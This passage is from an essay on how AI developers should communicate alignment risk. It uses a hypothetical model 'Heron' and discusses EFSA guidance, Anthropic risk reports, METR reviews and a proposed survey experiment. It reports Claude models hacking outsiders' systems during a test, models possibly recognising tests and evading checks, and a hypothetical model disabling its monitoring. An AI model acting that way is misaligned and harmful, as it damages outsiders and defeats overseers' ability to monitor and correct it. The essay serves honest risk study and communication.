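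Companies can be tempted to explain away bad news for this audience. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress after its Claude models had hacked outsiders' systems. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the open internet during a test, but not why it then broke into real systems. Anthropic could have told Congress what it knew about each.

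A journalist may have room for a single sentence, so the main limitation has to be in that sentence:

> In tests, Heron seriously broke our rules in 1 of every 10,000 everyday answers, and nobody can yet say what it would do if it could escape our control.

The company could add a note that it would be wrong to report either that Heron is safe or that its makers expect a disaster. This advice is a judgement based on the fact that many people never saw Evan Hubinger's remark about present models.

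Investors need to know what the same facts could cost them:

> Heron earns 40% of our revenue, and we have promised to withdraw it if it tries to disable its monitoring. We cannot estimate how likely that is. A serious failure could also harm people who never used Heron, and our insurance might not cover the claims.

The three versions can differ in emphasis, but not in how dangerous they make Heron seem. If a senator would feel misled after reading what the company told its investors, the company should rewrite the version for senators.

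### Two existing guides

Hart and colleagues wrote their guidance for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union. It divides readers into "entry", "informed" and "technical" levels. One news story can serve all three if the headline and opening are simple and the detail comes lower down. The guidance also lists eight ways to express uncertainty in an assessment, from a conclusion with no caveat to a graph of probabilities.

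The Heron statement follows several of EFSA's rules. It gives the failure rate as a frequency, attaches a probability to the range, and avoids vague words such as "about" next to a number. If experts can't assess a probability, EFSA wants them to say so explicitly, and its scale allows "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown" when the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

One of EFSA's rules would work badly for catastrophes. For entry-level readers, Hart and colleagues recommend stating how certain the experts are of the more likely outcome, because "5% certain" is a confusing way to describe something that probably won't happen. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, the headline would be that they are 95% certain there won't be one. Most people would want to hear about the 5% chance, so a developer should give both figures in the same sentence.

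EFSA also leaves decisions about managing a risk to the European Commission and national governments, so its staff present options without recommending any. An AI developer both assesses the risk and decides whether to release the product, so it has to explain its decision.

Hart and colleagues acknowledge that some of their advice rests on judgement. The research they selected covered six of the eight ways of expressing uncertainty, but not "inconclusive". EFSA therefore had the least evidence for the type of message most often needed about alignment.

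The Center for AI Safety's guide *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people who want to raise the subject in conversation to start from shared values, avoid jargon, mention real incidents, admit their own uncertainty and listen. It suggests saying "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". The Heron statement also does not use the word "alignment".

The guide says there is "a good chance" that people won't be able to control very capable AI, a phrase as vague as "serious possibility". It also calls it "extremely predictable" that people will feel hopeless if a speaker offers no hope, but the evidence is less clear. In Roniger's experiment, an article that covered only the risks still increased support for regulation. The advice to mention what the public can do, such as writing to elected representatives, has better support. The guide's examples of progress, including government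 tests of AI models, need more care because a listener can mistake the existence of a test for a good result.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

AI developers have also begun to publish long reports on the risks of their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

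By August 2026 the report had grown to 186 pages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating since February from "very low" to "low". Readers could not tell from those words alone whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are weaker, with two using "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model one time in three. If the checks fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 81. If they all fail for the same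 reason, such as the model recognising tests, they will still miss it one time in three. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The report also contains facts that a company might prefer to hide. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored, and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

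Readers need to know the reason for a reassuring conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

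"Outside reviewers agree that the risk is low" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out that their main reason for thinking so will weaken as models become more capable. If Ashdown reaches a similar conclusion about Heron, the developer should quote the reason along with the rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal report, and they expect different terms for later reviews. The promise that Heron's developer cannot veto Ashdown's review similarly helps readers judge how much control the developer has over it.

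A reviewer can also catch plain mistakes. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on AI that automates research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this.

The August report also shows how a bound can mislead when the true value is close to it. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the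 true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although the catastrophic risk was low.

Heron's developer could have the same trouble with its withdrawal condition if the records show a possible attempt to disable monitoring. A stricter promise would be to withdraw Heron "if it tries to disable them, or if we cannot rule out that it did".

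Outsiders can't check a claim without the evidence. METR's evaluators shared their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can so other scientists can form their own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she also argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

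Anthropic was more precise about the hacking incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no other cases as severe. These details let readers see what the company looked for and what it first missed. Readers can also see that the final result covers only one kind of incident and relies on a review by one of Anthropic's own models.

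### An experiment to test the statement

Researchers could test the Heron statement by randomly assigning people to read one of five texts:

- a description of Heron's features, with nothing about safety
- the reassuring version
- the hopeless version
- the full statement
- the full statement without its last paragraph

The first group would show how the full statement compares with silence, and the second would show how it compares with reassurance. The last group would show whether describing safeguards and possible responses makes a difference.

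| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Trust in the claim | Ask how accurate the text is and, separately, how safe Heron is |
| Trust in the source | Ask how honest and how competent the developer is |
| Perceived risk | Ask how likely an AI catastrophe is if nobody tries to prevent it |
| Efficacy | Ask how likely it is if governments and developers do try, and whether people like the participant can influence them |
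| A real action | Offer a guide to a genuine public consultation on AI, and count who spends at least two minutes reading it |

Asking readers for two estimates of the risk would distinguish fatalists from people who are only worried. The researchers should also ask readers whether they took the text to mean that nobody can guarantee alignment now, that nobody ever could, or that alignment will fail. The guide should be accurate and neutral, because it would be wrong to have people lobby a real government because of a misleading text about an invented product.

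Four weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions and then tell a random half of each group that Heron had disabled its monitoring and the company had withdrawn it. If admitting uncertainty protects trust when bad news arrives, people who had read the full statement should lose less trust in the developer than those who had read the reassuring one. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell everyone, including people who dropped out, that Heron was invented.

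The study would need to be large, because admitting uncertainty usually changes trust in the speaker by only a small amount. If two groups have *n* people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% significance level, *d* must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Rearranging gives:

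*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*²

For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, this is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,965 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 31,400 |

With 1,570 people per group, the difference in trust would have a 95% margin of error of 0.07 either way. If the researchers measured no difference, they could rule out all but a very small loss of trust. If 10% of the comparison group read the guide, the researchers could reliably detect a rise to about 13%.

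If 30% of participants dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would need to recruit about 11,200 people. Using a 1% significance threshold for each of the five outcomes, to limit false positives, would raise the total to about 16,700. Only half of each group would read about Heron's withdrawal, so the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect between those halves would be about 0.14.

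They should also decide in advance how each result would change the statement. For instance, if the last paragraph didn't make people feel more able to influence AI, the developer could shorten it but should keep the withdrawal condition, so that people can hold the company to its promise.
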